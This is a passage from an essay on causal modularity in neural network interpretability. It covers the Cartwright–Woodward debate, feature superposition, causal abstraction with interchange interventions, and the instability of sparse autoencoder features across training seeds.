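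Medical researchers usually account for the placebo effect by giving the control group a dummy treatment and comparing the groups, rather than looking for a way to give the drug without any placebo effect. Cartwright takes this as evidence that people can learn about causes without clean interventions, which change only one thing.

Cartwright later made a similar complaint about Hausman and Woodward's proof of the causal Markov condition. According to her, its premise is only that a relation is causal if it passes a particular kind of test. The premise does not require that people can use causes to manipulate their effects.

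### What each side conceded

Hausman and Woodward granted in 2004 that Cartwright had exposed "some gaps and difficulties" in their argument for the Markov condition. They were not persuaded by some of her criticisms of their views on causation and manipulation, but in their reply they only reconstructed the argument and disputed her claim that the condition typically fails when causes produce by-products at random.

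Woodward gave a fuller reply in a chapter of *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science* (Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens, 2008). He denies that causal claims make sense only when someone can carry out the relevant intervention. For example, every physically possible way of moving the moon twice as far away might also affect the tides in some other way, but we can still use Newtonian mechanics to work out what would happen to the tides if the moon were at that distance. He accepts as fair the complaint that his account is unclear about the sense in which interventions must be possible.

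Woodward also argues that experiments with side effects are often attempts to find out what a clean intervention would do. The neurobiologist Karl Lashley wanted to know whether blind rats use their visual cortex to run mazes, but he could not destroy it without damaging neighbouring areas, so he damaged different neighbouring areas in different groups of rats. Every group got worse at running the maze, so the damage to neighbouring areas was unlikely to explain all the results. Woodward reads placebo-controlled trials in the same way.

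He replies to the toaster example that one can unbolt the rack and move it independently of the lever, and that it doesn't matter whether the result still counts as a toaster. He then considers a harder case, in which two mental functions depend on some of the same neurons. If each function also has neurons of its own, one can disrupt those. If both use exactly the same neurons, he suggests that there is one mechanism with two functions. He does not discuss features that use the same neurons in different proportions, which superposition allows.

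By the end of the chapter, Woodward allows that modularity may sometimes fail. He compares assuming it to the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, which is usually right but occasionally produces illusions. He still thinks Cartwright's examples fall well short of showing that modularity fails in general. He also asks how scientists could learn anything by taking a system apart if a part's behaviour had no implications for how it would behave when they disturbed the other parts.

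In her reply in the same volume, Cartwright credits Woodward with discovering that an equation is causally correct if it keeps holding when someone intervenes on the causes it lists. But her proof of this covers only systems that meet certain axioms, so she does not accept it as a definition of causation. She thinks causation does not require modularity, and that modularity does not guarantee that causal knowledge will be useful. For example, stepping on the throttle makes a car go faster because of how the car is built, and real actions may disturb that arrangement. She agrees that it can be important to know whether changing one law changes another, but doesn't think this has any special connection with causation.

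Woodward's and Cartwright's positions are closer than Cartwright's titles suggest. Woodward accepts evidence from experiments with side effects. In *Causation*, Cartwright keeps modularity as a condition under which one kind of causal question has a clear answer, namely how much an effect would change if someone intervened to change its cause by one unit.

Woodward's argument about the toaster is the stronger one, since removing a bolt is easy, but it doesn't help much with superposed features. In the plane with three feature directions, the read-outs depend on one another arithmetically, and no change to the activation vector can remove that dependence. The closest equivalent to removing the bolt would be to overwrite neurons in the next layer, which is possible only if some of them each store a single read-out.

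### Subtracting the side effects

Cartwright's positive proposal is that an experiment with side effects can still measure a cause if one knows how large the side effects are. Suppose that raising u₁ by one unit changes x₁ by b₁, but also changes x₂ to xₙ by b₂ to bₙ. Suppose too that each unit of xⱼ changes the outcome by cⱼ. The outcome then changes by b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + bₙcₙ in total. Dividing by b₁ gives the measured effect per unit of x₁:

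measured effect = c₁ + A,  where A = (b₂c₂ + … + bₙcₙ)/b₁

With a clean intervention, A is zero. Cartwright argues that assuming this takes no less knowledge than assuming any other value. Sometimes we can be confident that A is zero. In an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, factory hooters sound in Manchester at the end of the working day, just as workers in London are leaving work. We know ways of sounding the Manchester hooters that could not affect the London workers by any other route. In other cases we may be able to measure A, for instance by blocking the route from u₁ to x₁ and measuring how much the outcome still changes as we vary u₁.

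A drug trial shows how the subtraction works. Suppose a dose raises the level of the drug in a patient's blood by 2 units, each unit brings recovery forward by 3 days, and the placebo effect brings it forward by another 4. Recovery then comes 10 days sooner, or 5 days per unit of the drug, so A is 2. In the control group, the dummy treatment brings recovery forward by 4 days. Subtracting this from 10 leaves 6 days, or the correct figure of 3 per unit. Random assignment alone would not give this answer, because it balances the patients' other characteristics between groups but does not remove the placebo effect, which comes from the treatment itself.

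Woodward points out that the subtraction assumes the drug works equally well with and without the placebo effect. If the drug worked only in patients who believed they had received it, this kind of trial would not reveal that.

### Trying the same with overlapping features

Cartwright's formula looks promising for steering, because a researcher who knows the feature directions can calculate how much steering changes each read-out. The calculations below apply the formula to the three directions in a plane and do not come from her paper. Suppose first that the output is a weighted sum of the read-outs:

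y = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃

Adding w₁ changes the read-outs by 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so these are the values of b₁, b₂ and b₃. The measured effect is

c₁ − ½c₂ − ½c₃

and the correction term A is −½(c₂ + c₃). To subtract it, the researcher has to know c₂ + c₃.

She could try to find out by steering along w₂ and w₃ as well. This gives her three measurements and three unknown strengths, which seems to be enough. But the three measured effects always add up to zero, so the third measurement adds nothing to the first two. Very different sets of strengths can therefore produce identical results:

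| Strengths (c₁, c₂, c₃) | Correction term A for feature 1 | Effect of adding w₁ | Effect of adding w₂ | Effect of adding w₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| (0, −1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| (3, 2, 2) | −2 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

In the first row, only feature 1 affects the output. In the second, feature 1 has no effect, and steering towards it raises the output only by weakening two features that lower the output.

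No other steering vector would help, because any change to the activations shifts the three read-outs by amounts that add up to zero. Adding the same number to all three strengths therefore makes no difference to any measured effect. Lashley could vary which neighbouring areas he damaged, and a drug trial can use a dummy treatment. The equivalent here would be a vector that lowers the second and third read-outs by 1/2 each and leaves the first unchanged, but no such vector exists because those changes add up to −1.

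The researcher can still learn how much the strengths differ. Here c₁ must be larger than both c₂ and c₃ by 1. She can also predict the effect of adding any other vector. For example, adding 2w₁ + w₂ will raise the output by 1.5 whichever row is correct. But she can't determine how much of that effect is due to each feature.

For d features in m dimensions, the output is

y = cᵀWᵀh = (Wc)ᵀh

where c is the list of strengths. Steering experiments can reveal Wc, which has only m entries, while c has d. There are therefore at least d − m independent ways to change the strengths without changing any result. If each latent in the Gemma autoencoder counts as a feature, that is at least 63,232 ways.

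A researcher could choose the set of strengths with the smallest sum of squares, which in the plane is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). This gives a unique answer, but only by convention, since the other sets fit the experimental results equally well.

The difficulty concerns only read-out strengths. If "feature 1" means the value that earlier layers write into the activations, interference is part of its effect and does not need to be subtracted.

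It is also unclear whether a purely linear layer has separate strengths to discover. All three rows of the table give the same output for every activation vector, so they may just describe one layer in three ways. But if the network stores each read-out in its own neuron, there is a fact about which row is correct. A researcher could discover it by raising the first neuron's value by 1 and leaving the other two alone, which would change the output by c₁.

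### Assumptions that could settle the strengths

Thresholds can make the strengths measurable. Suppose the next layer applies a ReLU to each read-out before multiplying it by its strength. On an input that activates only feature 1, at a value of 1, the rectified read-outs are (1, 0, 0) and the output is c₁. The corresponding inputs for features 2 and 3 give c₂ and c₃, so the three rows of the table now give different predictions. Without the ReLU, the output for feature 1 alone would be c₁ − ½c₂ − ½c₃, so inputs with one active feature would not be enough to determine the strengths.

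The threshold also lets the researcher measure a side effect separately. Suppose only feature 2 is active, at 1, and she gradually increases the amount of w₁ she adds. The first read-out starts at −1/2, so at first only the fall in the second read-out affects the output, which changes by −½c₂ per unit of w₁. Once she has added half a unit, the first read-out passes zero, and the output changes by c₁ − ½c₂ per unit. The difference between the two rates is c₁. With strengths of (3, 2, 2), for example, the output falls by 1 per unit and then rises by 2, so c₁ is 3. Steering too weakly to switch on feature 1 therefore serves as the dummy treatment.

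This method requires the researcher to know that the next layer reads these directions through separate thresholds. In a language model, many neurons may respond to the same vector and switch on at different strengths, so a change in the rate may not come from feature 1.

She could instead assume that few features affect the output. If at most one strength in the plane is non-zero, only (1, 0, 0) fits the results in the table. More generally, if at most k strengths are non-zero and every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, only one set of strengths fits the results, because two such sets can differ in at most 2k strengths. In Gemma's case k could be at most 1,152, since 2k cannot exceed the layer's width of 2,304. But if the true strengths were (0, −1, −1), assuming a single cause would lead her to wrongly conclude that feature 1 affects the output, so she would need a reason beyond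 these results to expect so few causes.

It also helps if few features are active at once and thresholds remove the read-outs of the rest. When features 1 and 2 are both active at 1, the read-outs are (1/2, 1/2, −1), and the ReLU sets the third to zero. The researcher can then measure c₁ and c₂ by making small, separate changes to the first two read-outs. She can measure c₃ on inputs where feature 3 is active.

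Even with the strengths settled, the correction can vary between prompts. On a prompt where feature 2 is active at 1, adding w₁ changes the output by −½c₂ through feature 2. On a prompt where no feature is active, the ReLU removes this side effect, so no correction is needed. A researcher who measured the correction on the first prompt and subtracted it on the second would introduce an error of ½c₂.

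## Weaker forms of modularity and the claims they support

Cartwright and Woodward disagreed about whether causation needs modularity. Researchers can also require modularity only on some prompts, up to some steering strength, or for some kinds of intervention. Each restriction makes the condition easier for overlapping features to meet and narrows the claim that an experiment supports.

The examples below again use the three directions in a plane. The next layer has one neuron per feature, and neuron i has activation Rᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the read-out for feature i.

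### One intervention in one background

Under Woodward's definition, X is a cause of Y if at least one possible intervention on X changes Y in the stated background conditions. Suppose the background is inputs that activate only feature 1, with a value of 1. Adding w₁ then changes the three neurons' activations from (1, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0), so it is a clean intervention on R₁. If this changes the output, R₁ is a cause of the output in this background.

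The definition requires only that a clean intervention be possible, so the researcher's own manipulation need not be clean. When feature 2 has value 1 and the other features are inactive, adding w₁ raises R₁ but also lowers R₂. Adding 2w₁ + w₂ instead raises R₁ to 1 and leaves the other two neurons unchanged, so a clean intervention on R₁ exists here too.

When features 2 and 3 are both active at 1, the read-outs are (−1, 1/2, 1/2). Switching on neuron 1 requires a positive r₁. Because the three read-outs always add up to zero, r₂ + r₃ would then be negative, and at least one of neurons 2 and 3 would fall from 1/2 to 0. To switch on neuron 1 alone, the researcher would therefore have to overwrite the neuron itself instead of changing the activation vector.

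A claim that meets only this condition may hold on only one prompt. Woodward notes that people tend to prefer more stable causal relations, with good reason, because these carry over to new situations and are more useful for prediction.

### Equations that hold up to a certain strength

Hausman and Woodward's version of modularity requires the other equations to still hold under interventions within some range of values. In the pentagon of five features, subtracting 0.31 before each ReLU keeps the other four neurons at 0 when only feature 1 is active and its value is at most 1. Above 1, the neighbouring neurons become active, so a model in which each neuron depends only on its own feature is no longer correct.

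Subtracting 0.62 instead would extend the range to 2, but the neurons would miss any feature weaker than 0.62. A network can therefore tolerate stronger interventions only by becoming less sensitive to weak features.

To establish such a range, a researcher has to steer at several strengths and find where the other equations start to fail. She can then claim that the feature has a certain effect up to that strength.

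Setting a feature to a low strength still causes interference if overlapping features are already active. In the plane, with feature 2 active at 1 and feature 1 set to f₁, the second neuron's value is 1 − f₁/2 until it reaches zero, so any positive f₁ lowers it below 1.

### Features that are active together

A researcher could instead require independent fixability only among features that occur together, so that each of these can be set separately, and ignore combinations that never occur. Geiger and colleagues use a similar restriction when they test explanations by copying activations between runs. They interpret a hidden layer's values only if some input produces them.

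Any two of the three feature directions in the plane are linearly independent, so inputs meet this condition unless all three features are active.

Checking every possible active set in a large dictionary is infeasible, because there are about 10⁷⁸ ways to choose 20 latents from 65,536. But if no two directions have an inner product larger than μ in absolute value, every set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is linearly independent. In the plane, μ is 1/2, so every pair is guaranteed to be independent. If the Gemma dictionary's directions were as evenly spread as the Welch bound allows, μ would be 0.0205, and the guarantee would cover every set of up to 49. With random directions and a largest overlap of 0.13, it covers only sets of up to 8, although most larger sets would also be independent.

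This condition supports claims such as "among prompts that activate these features, changing this one has this effect". Steering can create a combination of features that didn't occur in any text the researcher sampled, so she needs to check the active set with the added feature and confirm that later layers read it correctly.

### Leakage below a stated bound

Approximate modularity allows changes to one part to affect the others a little. Its best-known precursor is near-decomposability, which the economist Herbert Simon developed in the early 1960s. In a nearly decomposable system, interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. Each part behaves almost independently over a short period, but over a longer period it responds to the overall state of the others. In a building with well-insulated rooms, for instance, temperatures even out quickly within each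 room and slowly between rooms.

Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023), in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, argue that causal inference needs variables to be independent only at the scale of interest. Someone studying how rainfall affects crops over five years can ignore the effect of crops on rainfall, even if farming changes the climate in the long run. They attribute much of this independence to physical forces weakening with distance. Lighting a candle with a match doesn't warm a nearby dinner plate, though lighting it with a flamethrower would.

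Features in the same layer have no such distance between them. When there are more features than dimensions, the total squared overlap has a minimum above zero, and moving features apart only changes which pairs overlap.

A researcher can make the condition precise by choosing a bound ε and requiring that raising one feature by one unit move no other read-out by more than ε. The plane fails for any ε below 1/2, while evenly spread directions in the Gemma example would pass with ε at 0.021. But small changes in many read-outs can add up. If a later neuron sums 100 read-outs that each rise by 0.0205, it changes by 2.05, about twice the intended change in the target. It is therefore safer to bound the change in the output the researcher wants to explain.

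Geiger and colleagues define approximation in this more general way. A researcher chooses a measure of the gap between a network and a simpler model of it, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average gap. In one of their examples, the simpler model adds only multiples of ten. If it rounds both numbers down before adding them, its answer is 10 less than the true sum rounded down whenever their last digits add up to ten or more. This happens 45 per cent of the time, so the average gap is 4.5 and the largest is 10. The average could suit a summary of typical behaviour, but a safety claim about every permitted input must use the largest gap.

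### Blocks of overlapping features

A researcher can also treat overlapping features as a single variable. Geiger and colleagues define variable merge, which replaces a group of variables with one variable whose values are the combinations of theirs. Suppose a layer has four dimensions, with features 1 to 3 in one plane and features 4 to 6 in a second plane perpendicular to it. If each plane counts as one variable with two coordinates, a researcher can set the first variable to any vector in its plane without changing a read-out in the second plane.

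Modularity between the blocks is then exact, however much the features inside each block overlap. In the original example, though, all three features belong to one block, the activation vector h.

Weinberger and colleagues note that coarser variables can be independent when finer ones are not. Where a coffee cup's owner sits may very slightly affect the exact positions of the cup's atoms through gravity, but it does not meaningfully affect the position of the cup as a whole. A network could likewise be modular when described in terms of neurons, not modular in terms of features, and modular again in terms of blocks.

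Blocks don't reduce the overlap that a layer must contain. The 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma layer could form 1,152 perpendicular planes, with about 57 of the 65,536 latents in each. If the directions were evenly spaced within each plane, neighbours would be 6.3 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.99. The total squared overlap per latent would still be at its minimum of 27.4, but all of it would be with latents in the same block.

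An experiment on a block of features supports a claim about the whole block, such as "this set of features about France affects the language of the answer", but can't show which feature in it is responsible. Trained features may not fall into perpendicular blocks. If each block overlaps slightly with the next, exact modularity may require merging them all into one block that covers the whole layer. Ignoring overlaps below a cut-off gives smaller blocks, but these are only approximately modular.

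### A stated set of permitted interventions

Most current attempts to match a network with an algorithm use causal abstraction. Under this approach, a simple causal model has to predict the network's behaviour for a stated set of interventions, but not necessarily for others.

Geiger and colleagues connect the two models with an alignment, which assigns each variable in the simple model a group of variables in the network. The groups don't overlap. For each group, a map π translates the group's values into values of the matching variable in the simple model. For instance, π might translate the values of four neurons into "true" or "false". The comparison excludes network variables outside these groups.

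Together, these maps give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the simple model, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model. Write L for the network, H for the simple model and i for an intervention. The simple model is an exact abstraction if, for every permitted i,

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

where "Solve" gives the values of all the variables once the intervention has taken effect. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model.

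The permitted interventions are usually interchange interventions, which patch activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the simple model and compares the outputs. Running both models on the same inputs determines π for the hidden variables, because π maps the values of a group of neurons on each input to the value of the simple variable on that input. If two inputs give the neurons the same values but give the simple variable different ones, the alignment fails before any intervention.

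Geiger and colleagues' small network that checks whether two inputs are both 1 can serve as a worked case. The simple model stores the inputs as A = x₁ and B = x₂, and outputs 1 if both are 1. The network stores a version rotated by 20 degrees in two neurons,

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂,  y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs 1 if 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ equals 2, apart from rounding. The swaps below are not from their paper. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the researcher copies A from the source. The simple model then has A = 1 and B = 1, so it outputs 1.

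| | Base (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Neurons after the swap | Network's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy neuron 1 | (0.34, 0.94) | (0.94, −0.34) | (0.94, 0.94) | 0 |
| Undo the rotation, copy coordinate 1, rotate back | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.28, 0.60) | 1 |

In the first row, the weighted sum is 1.77, so the network outputs 0, which differs from the simple model's output. In the second row, the sum is 2 and the two outputs match.

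Researchers can summarise such tests with interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the two models give the same output. With four possible inputs, there are 16 ways to choose a base and a source when swapping A. The rotated coordinates give the right answer all 16 times. The neurons give it 13 times, an accuracy of 81 per cent, even though they are the wrong variables. They score this high because the right answer is 0 in 12 of the 16 cases, and they get all 12 right. They get only one of the other four right. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a poor alignment would score.

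### Searching for the rotated directions

In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so distributed alignment search learns it. The researcher first writes down a simple model and decides how many rotated coordinates each of its variables may occupy. The method then repeatedly runs the network on a base input and a source input, rotates their activations, copies the coordinates for one variable from source to base, rotates the result back and finishes the run. If the output differs from the simple model's prediction, an optimiser adjusts the rotation but leaves the network's weights unchanged.

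A researcher should test the finished alignment on swaps that the optimiser did not use. If the task is small enough, she can test every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to compare two pairs of shapes. The task has 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 single-source swaps for each of the simple model's two intermediate variables and 531,441 double-source swaps that replace both. They checked all of these in code and found that the network and the simple model match on every one.

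For a language model, she has to test a sample of the possible swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses a standard bound that shows 738 random swaps are enough to estimate the accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, if she fixes the number in advance. The accuracy also depends on how she chooses the swaps. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests a much milder set of interventions than swapping it with probability 0.5, so the two results support different claims.

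Superposition is less of an obstacle here because the rotation has to separate only the variables in the simple model. In the plane, suppose inputs activate at most one feature, at 1, and the output is R₁. A simple model whose only variable is feature 1 then correctly predicts the output after every swap along w₁. This changes if the output is R₁ + R₂ and the simple model also includes feature 2. Copying the first read-out from an input where feature 1 is active into one where feature 2 is active gives read-outs of (1, 1/4, −5/4). The network then outputs 1.25, while the simple model predicts 2.

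A simple model can also be right for every input and still fail when a researcher swaps activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  Y₃ = x₁ + x₂,  Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)

Geiger and colleagues remove Y₃ by letting Z depend directly on the inputs, then merge Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable that records only which input number is larger. The resulting simple model outputs that number. On the input (3, 5), the simple model and the network both output 5. If a researcher then replaces Y₁ and Y₂ with their values from a run on (5, 3), which are 2 and 0, the simple model selects the first number, 3, but the network outputs ½(2 + 0 + 8), which is still 5. The example therefore works only if the permitted interventions are limited to the inputs, a restriction that Geiger and colleagues do not mention.

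Success on swaps is also weak evidence about steering, since adding a multiple of a direction often produces activations that no input would produce. The translation between the network and the algorithm needs limits too, because unrestricted maps can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, restate causal abstraction in category theory, which describes structures through the maps between them. They consider three concepts stored along three lines in a plane, much like the features here. The map from the three concept values to the activations can't be reversed, and they call such a model "lax". In a "strict" model, every joint intervention is a combination of interventions on single variables. They describe training a sparse autoencoder as a search for a strict summary of a lax network.

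This is a clear statement of the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that such a summary exists. In the plane, a strict model would have to allow both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) as feature values. Both produce an activation vector of zero, so the network responds to them identically. Either the summary gives them the same effects, or the permitted interventions must exclude one of them. An autoencoder that allows only a few active latents in effect restricts the interventions in this way.

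### Details that make no difference

Woodward's condition of conditional independence can also be called conditional irrelevance. Under this condition, once interventions have fixed the high-level variables U, which are far fewer than the low-level variables L, any change in L that is consistent with U makes no difference to the outcome E. Temperature and pressure meet it for a gas.

In the plane, the first read-out meets this condition if the output is R₁. It doesn't if the output is R₁ + R₂, because that sum depends on how the researcher sets the read-out as well as on its value. The first two read-outs together would meet the condition, but only because fixing both fixes h, which leaves no detail to vary. This is why U has to be much smaller than L.

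An exact causal abstraction implies conditional irrelevance for the interventions it permits. The simple model receives only the high-level value, so any two low-level settings with the same high-level value must give the same output. The network that computes the larger of two numbers violates this condition. On the input (3, 5), setting Y₁ and Y₂ to (2, 0) gives an output of 5 and setting them to (4, 0) gives 6, though both settings mean that the first number is larger.

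Woodward allows the condition to hold only for most values of the variables, or for the most likely ones. He also allows U to account for most, rather than all, of the variation in E that L explains. For example, suppose an output depends on a single direction in activation space, and a researcher has found a direction 20 degrees away from it. If activations vary equally and independently in every direction, the read-out along her direction explains cos² 20°, or 88 per cent, of the variation in the output. Whether the other 12 per cent matters depends on the claim she wants to make.

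The condition also depends on the outcome being explained. Woodward's example is a standard model of the neuron in which the overall voltage across the cell membrane explains the shape of the electrical pulse. The same model can't explain how the neuron's branches behave. Woodward warns that suitable high-level variables are usually hard to find, and that some fields may not have any.

To claim that a feature has the same role wherever it is active, a researcher would have to hold the feature's value fixed and vary the other activations across all the kinds of prompts that activate the feature. If the feature's effect depends on a second feature, U has to include the second feature.

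The table orders the conditions roughly by the strength of the claims they support. A system can meet one without meeting those above it.

| Condition | What a researcher must check | Strongest claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One intervention in a stated background | The manipulation affects the output only through the chosen variable on this prompt | "This change, here, had this effect" |
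| Invariance within a range | The other equations hold at every strength up to a stated limit | "Up to this strength, here, changing this feature has this effect" |
| Modularity on the active set | The features present, including any added one, can be set separately and later layers read them correctly | "On prompts with these features, changing this one has this effect" |
| Approximate modularity | The combined leakage changes the output by less than a stated bound | "This feature has this effect, to within this error" |
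| Modularity of blocks | Setting one group of features leaves the other groups unchanged | "This group of features has this effect, whatever the other groups are doing" |
| Modularity relative to permitted interventions | The simple model predicts the network's output on new swaps, and does better than a poor alignment would | "Under these interventions, the network uses this variable as the simple model does" |
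| Conditional irrelevance | With the feature's value fixed, varying the other activations doesn't change the stated outcome on any kind of prompt that activates the feature | "This feature has this role wherever it is active" |

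## Whether recovered features are the right variables

Every version of modularity applies to a set of variables. In the examples so far, the feature directions were given, but in a trained language model nobody knows them. A researcher has a dictionary of latents instead, so the result of a modularity test depends on how well those latents match whatever the model uses.

A poor match between the recovered latents and the network's features can make a researcher measure a false leak. Suppose a network stores two features along perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, but the researcher's second latent has the direction w₁ + w₂. Adding one unit of that latent raises feature 1 as well as feature 2, so she records a leak between features that don't overlap.

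A dictionary can also hide a real failure of modularity. Take the three directions in a plane, and suppose the researcher's dictionary has only two latents, one along w₁ and one perpendicular to it. Adding w₁ leaves the second latent's read-out unchanged, so the dictionary passes the test. But adding w₁ also lowers the read-outs of features 2 and 3 by 1/2 each, and she misses this because neither latent represents feature 2 or 3.

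Someone who believes that features are modular can therefore attribute any leak to the dictionary, and a critic can attribute any clean result to it too. To make progress, they need evidence about the dictionaries themselves.

### How training miscuts features

Training optimizes a sparse autoencoder to rebuild activations accurately with few active latents, which is not the same as finding the model's features. These goals differ most clearly when one feature occurs only alongside another. Suppose feature 1 is "this word begins with S" and feature 2 is "this word is *short*", with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ and values of 0 or 1. The activations are then 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with latents along w₁ and w₂ uses both to rebuild w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with latents along w₁ and w₁ + w₂ can use only the second, if the first is inactive on *short*. The second dictionary rebuilds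 the activations equally well and has a smaller sparsity penalty.

Chanin and colleagues named this absorption, because the latent for *short* absorbs a case that belongs to the latent for S. Absorption would mislead a modularity test in two ways. Setting the *short* latent to zero on the word *short* removes both features, so the intervention appears to leak from one feature to the other. Setting the S latent to zero there does nothing, which looks like evidence that the model ignores the first letter.

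Shi and colleagues describe a case that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B in 2025, in which a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on *short*, but a latent for that word did. Setting the word latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6 points. No other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the first-letter component from the word latent's direction. The average rate of such absorption across many dictionaries reached about 35 per cent, but this figure depends on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and their tests on trained models covered only first letters.

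Dictionaries can also split one feature into many latents. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary of two latents, so a split doesn't show that the data contain finer features. In GPT-2 small, they found a binary fact about position spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small, mostly separate set of prompts. Setting one of the ten to zero would affect few prompts and could be mistaken for a clean intervention on a narrow cause. If the ten directions were nearly parallel, steering along one would also raise the read-outs of the other nine, even though there was only one variable to change.

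A single latent can also combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents and explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions, using about four latents for each. If a latent combines "French" and "legal", steering it will change both. Whether that counts as a leak depends on whether the model treats the combination as one thing. We can't tell from this experiment, because Leask and colleagues decomposed the directions without intervening on the model.

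A merged latent may even be correct. Narrow dictionaries tend to merge features that occur together, but some networks do too. The small networks of Prieto and colleagues, for example, merge "December" and "Christmas".

### Different seeds, different latents

If a model had one correct set of features and autoencoders found it, they should learn the same features whatever their random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They matched the latents in each pair one-to-one to maximise the overall similarity of their directions. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

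For Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents trained from different seeds shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the share was 30 per cent with dictionaries of 131,000 latents. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared latents had clear descriptions, so any one dictionary probably misses features that another would find.

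These percentages depend on the autoencoder and how long it was trained. Larger dictionaries shared fewer latents, longer training increased sharing, and autoencoders with an older sparsity penalty shared more than those with a fixed number of active latents. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94 per cent of the latents in dictionaries of only 3,072. Leask and colleagues used a looser criterion, which compared only decoder directions and allowed two latents to share a counterpart.

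Unstable latents may matter less than we would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear under a new seed. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text, while the unstable ones had weak individual effects. But the unstable latents lay in low-dimensional subspaces that did recur, as if each run had produced different axes for the same plane. In that case, testing individual latents for modularity would give different results for different seeds, but testing each subspace as a single block could give the same result across seeds.

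Causal claims depend more on whether matched latents have the same effects than on whether they point the same way. Li (2026) compared effects directly in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, though in image models. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its match from another seed, and counted the pair as passing if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions.

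Direction alone was a poor guide. When Li kept every direction but shuffled the encoder weights that decide when each latent is active, no pair passed. Li also measured how far two latents differ in what they add to the layer, using

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ measures how well their activity agrees across parts of the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Predicting a pass whenever this error was at most 0.25 went wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs in the main test. The best possible value of r gives an error of 1 − c²ρ², so a pair with a cosine of 0.7 can't do better than 0.51. Some latents that Paulo and Belrose count as shared would therefore probably fail a test like Li's.

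The usual scores may not reveal the problem, even with more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that reconstruction and several other scores were often close to their final values after 25 to 50 million tokens of training, while the match between individual latents kept improving with more tokens.

### What descriptions and scores leave out

Researchers usually choose latents by their descriptions, which come from the texts that activate them. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten latents that each respond to a particular person's name in the same grammatical role. All ten responded to every reworded prompt, so their descriptions differ only in the name, but their causal effects differed much more. Ablating the latents for Jane, Tom and Mary did the most damage, while the most selective latents, for Sid, Eve and Adam, had small effects. The correlation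 between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With ten latents, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9 per cent of the time, so the negative relation is uncertain. The spread in effects is more useful, because a latent with little effect will also appear to have few side effects.

The effect can also change with the dictionary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared latents for single tokens across six language models and three families of autoencoder. Ablating such a latent lowered the model's score for its token, but a latent that was necessary in one family could be redundant in another. A description of what activates a latent also may not describe what the latent does. In *From Input to Output* (2026), one latent responds to mentions of eligibility and promotes words about applying. It could reasonably be named after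 either, and the two names suggest different variables.

Good scores for a whole dictionary don't show that its features are the right variables either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9 per cent.

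They then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near their random starting values, and compared them with ordinary ones:

| Test | Held near random | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a concept from a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

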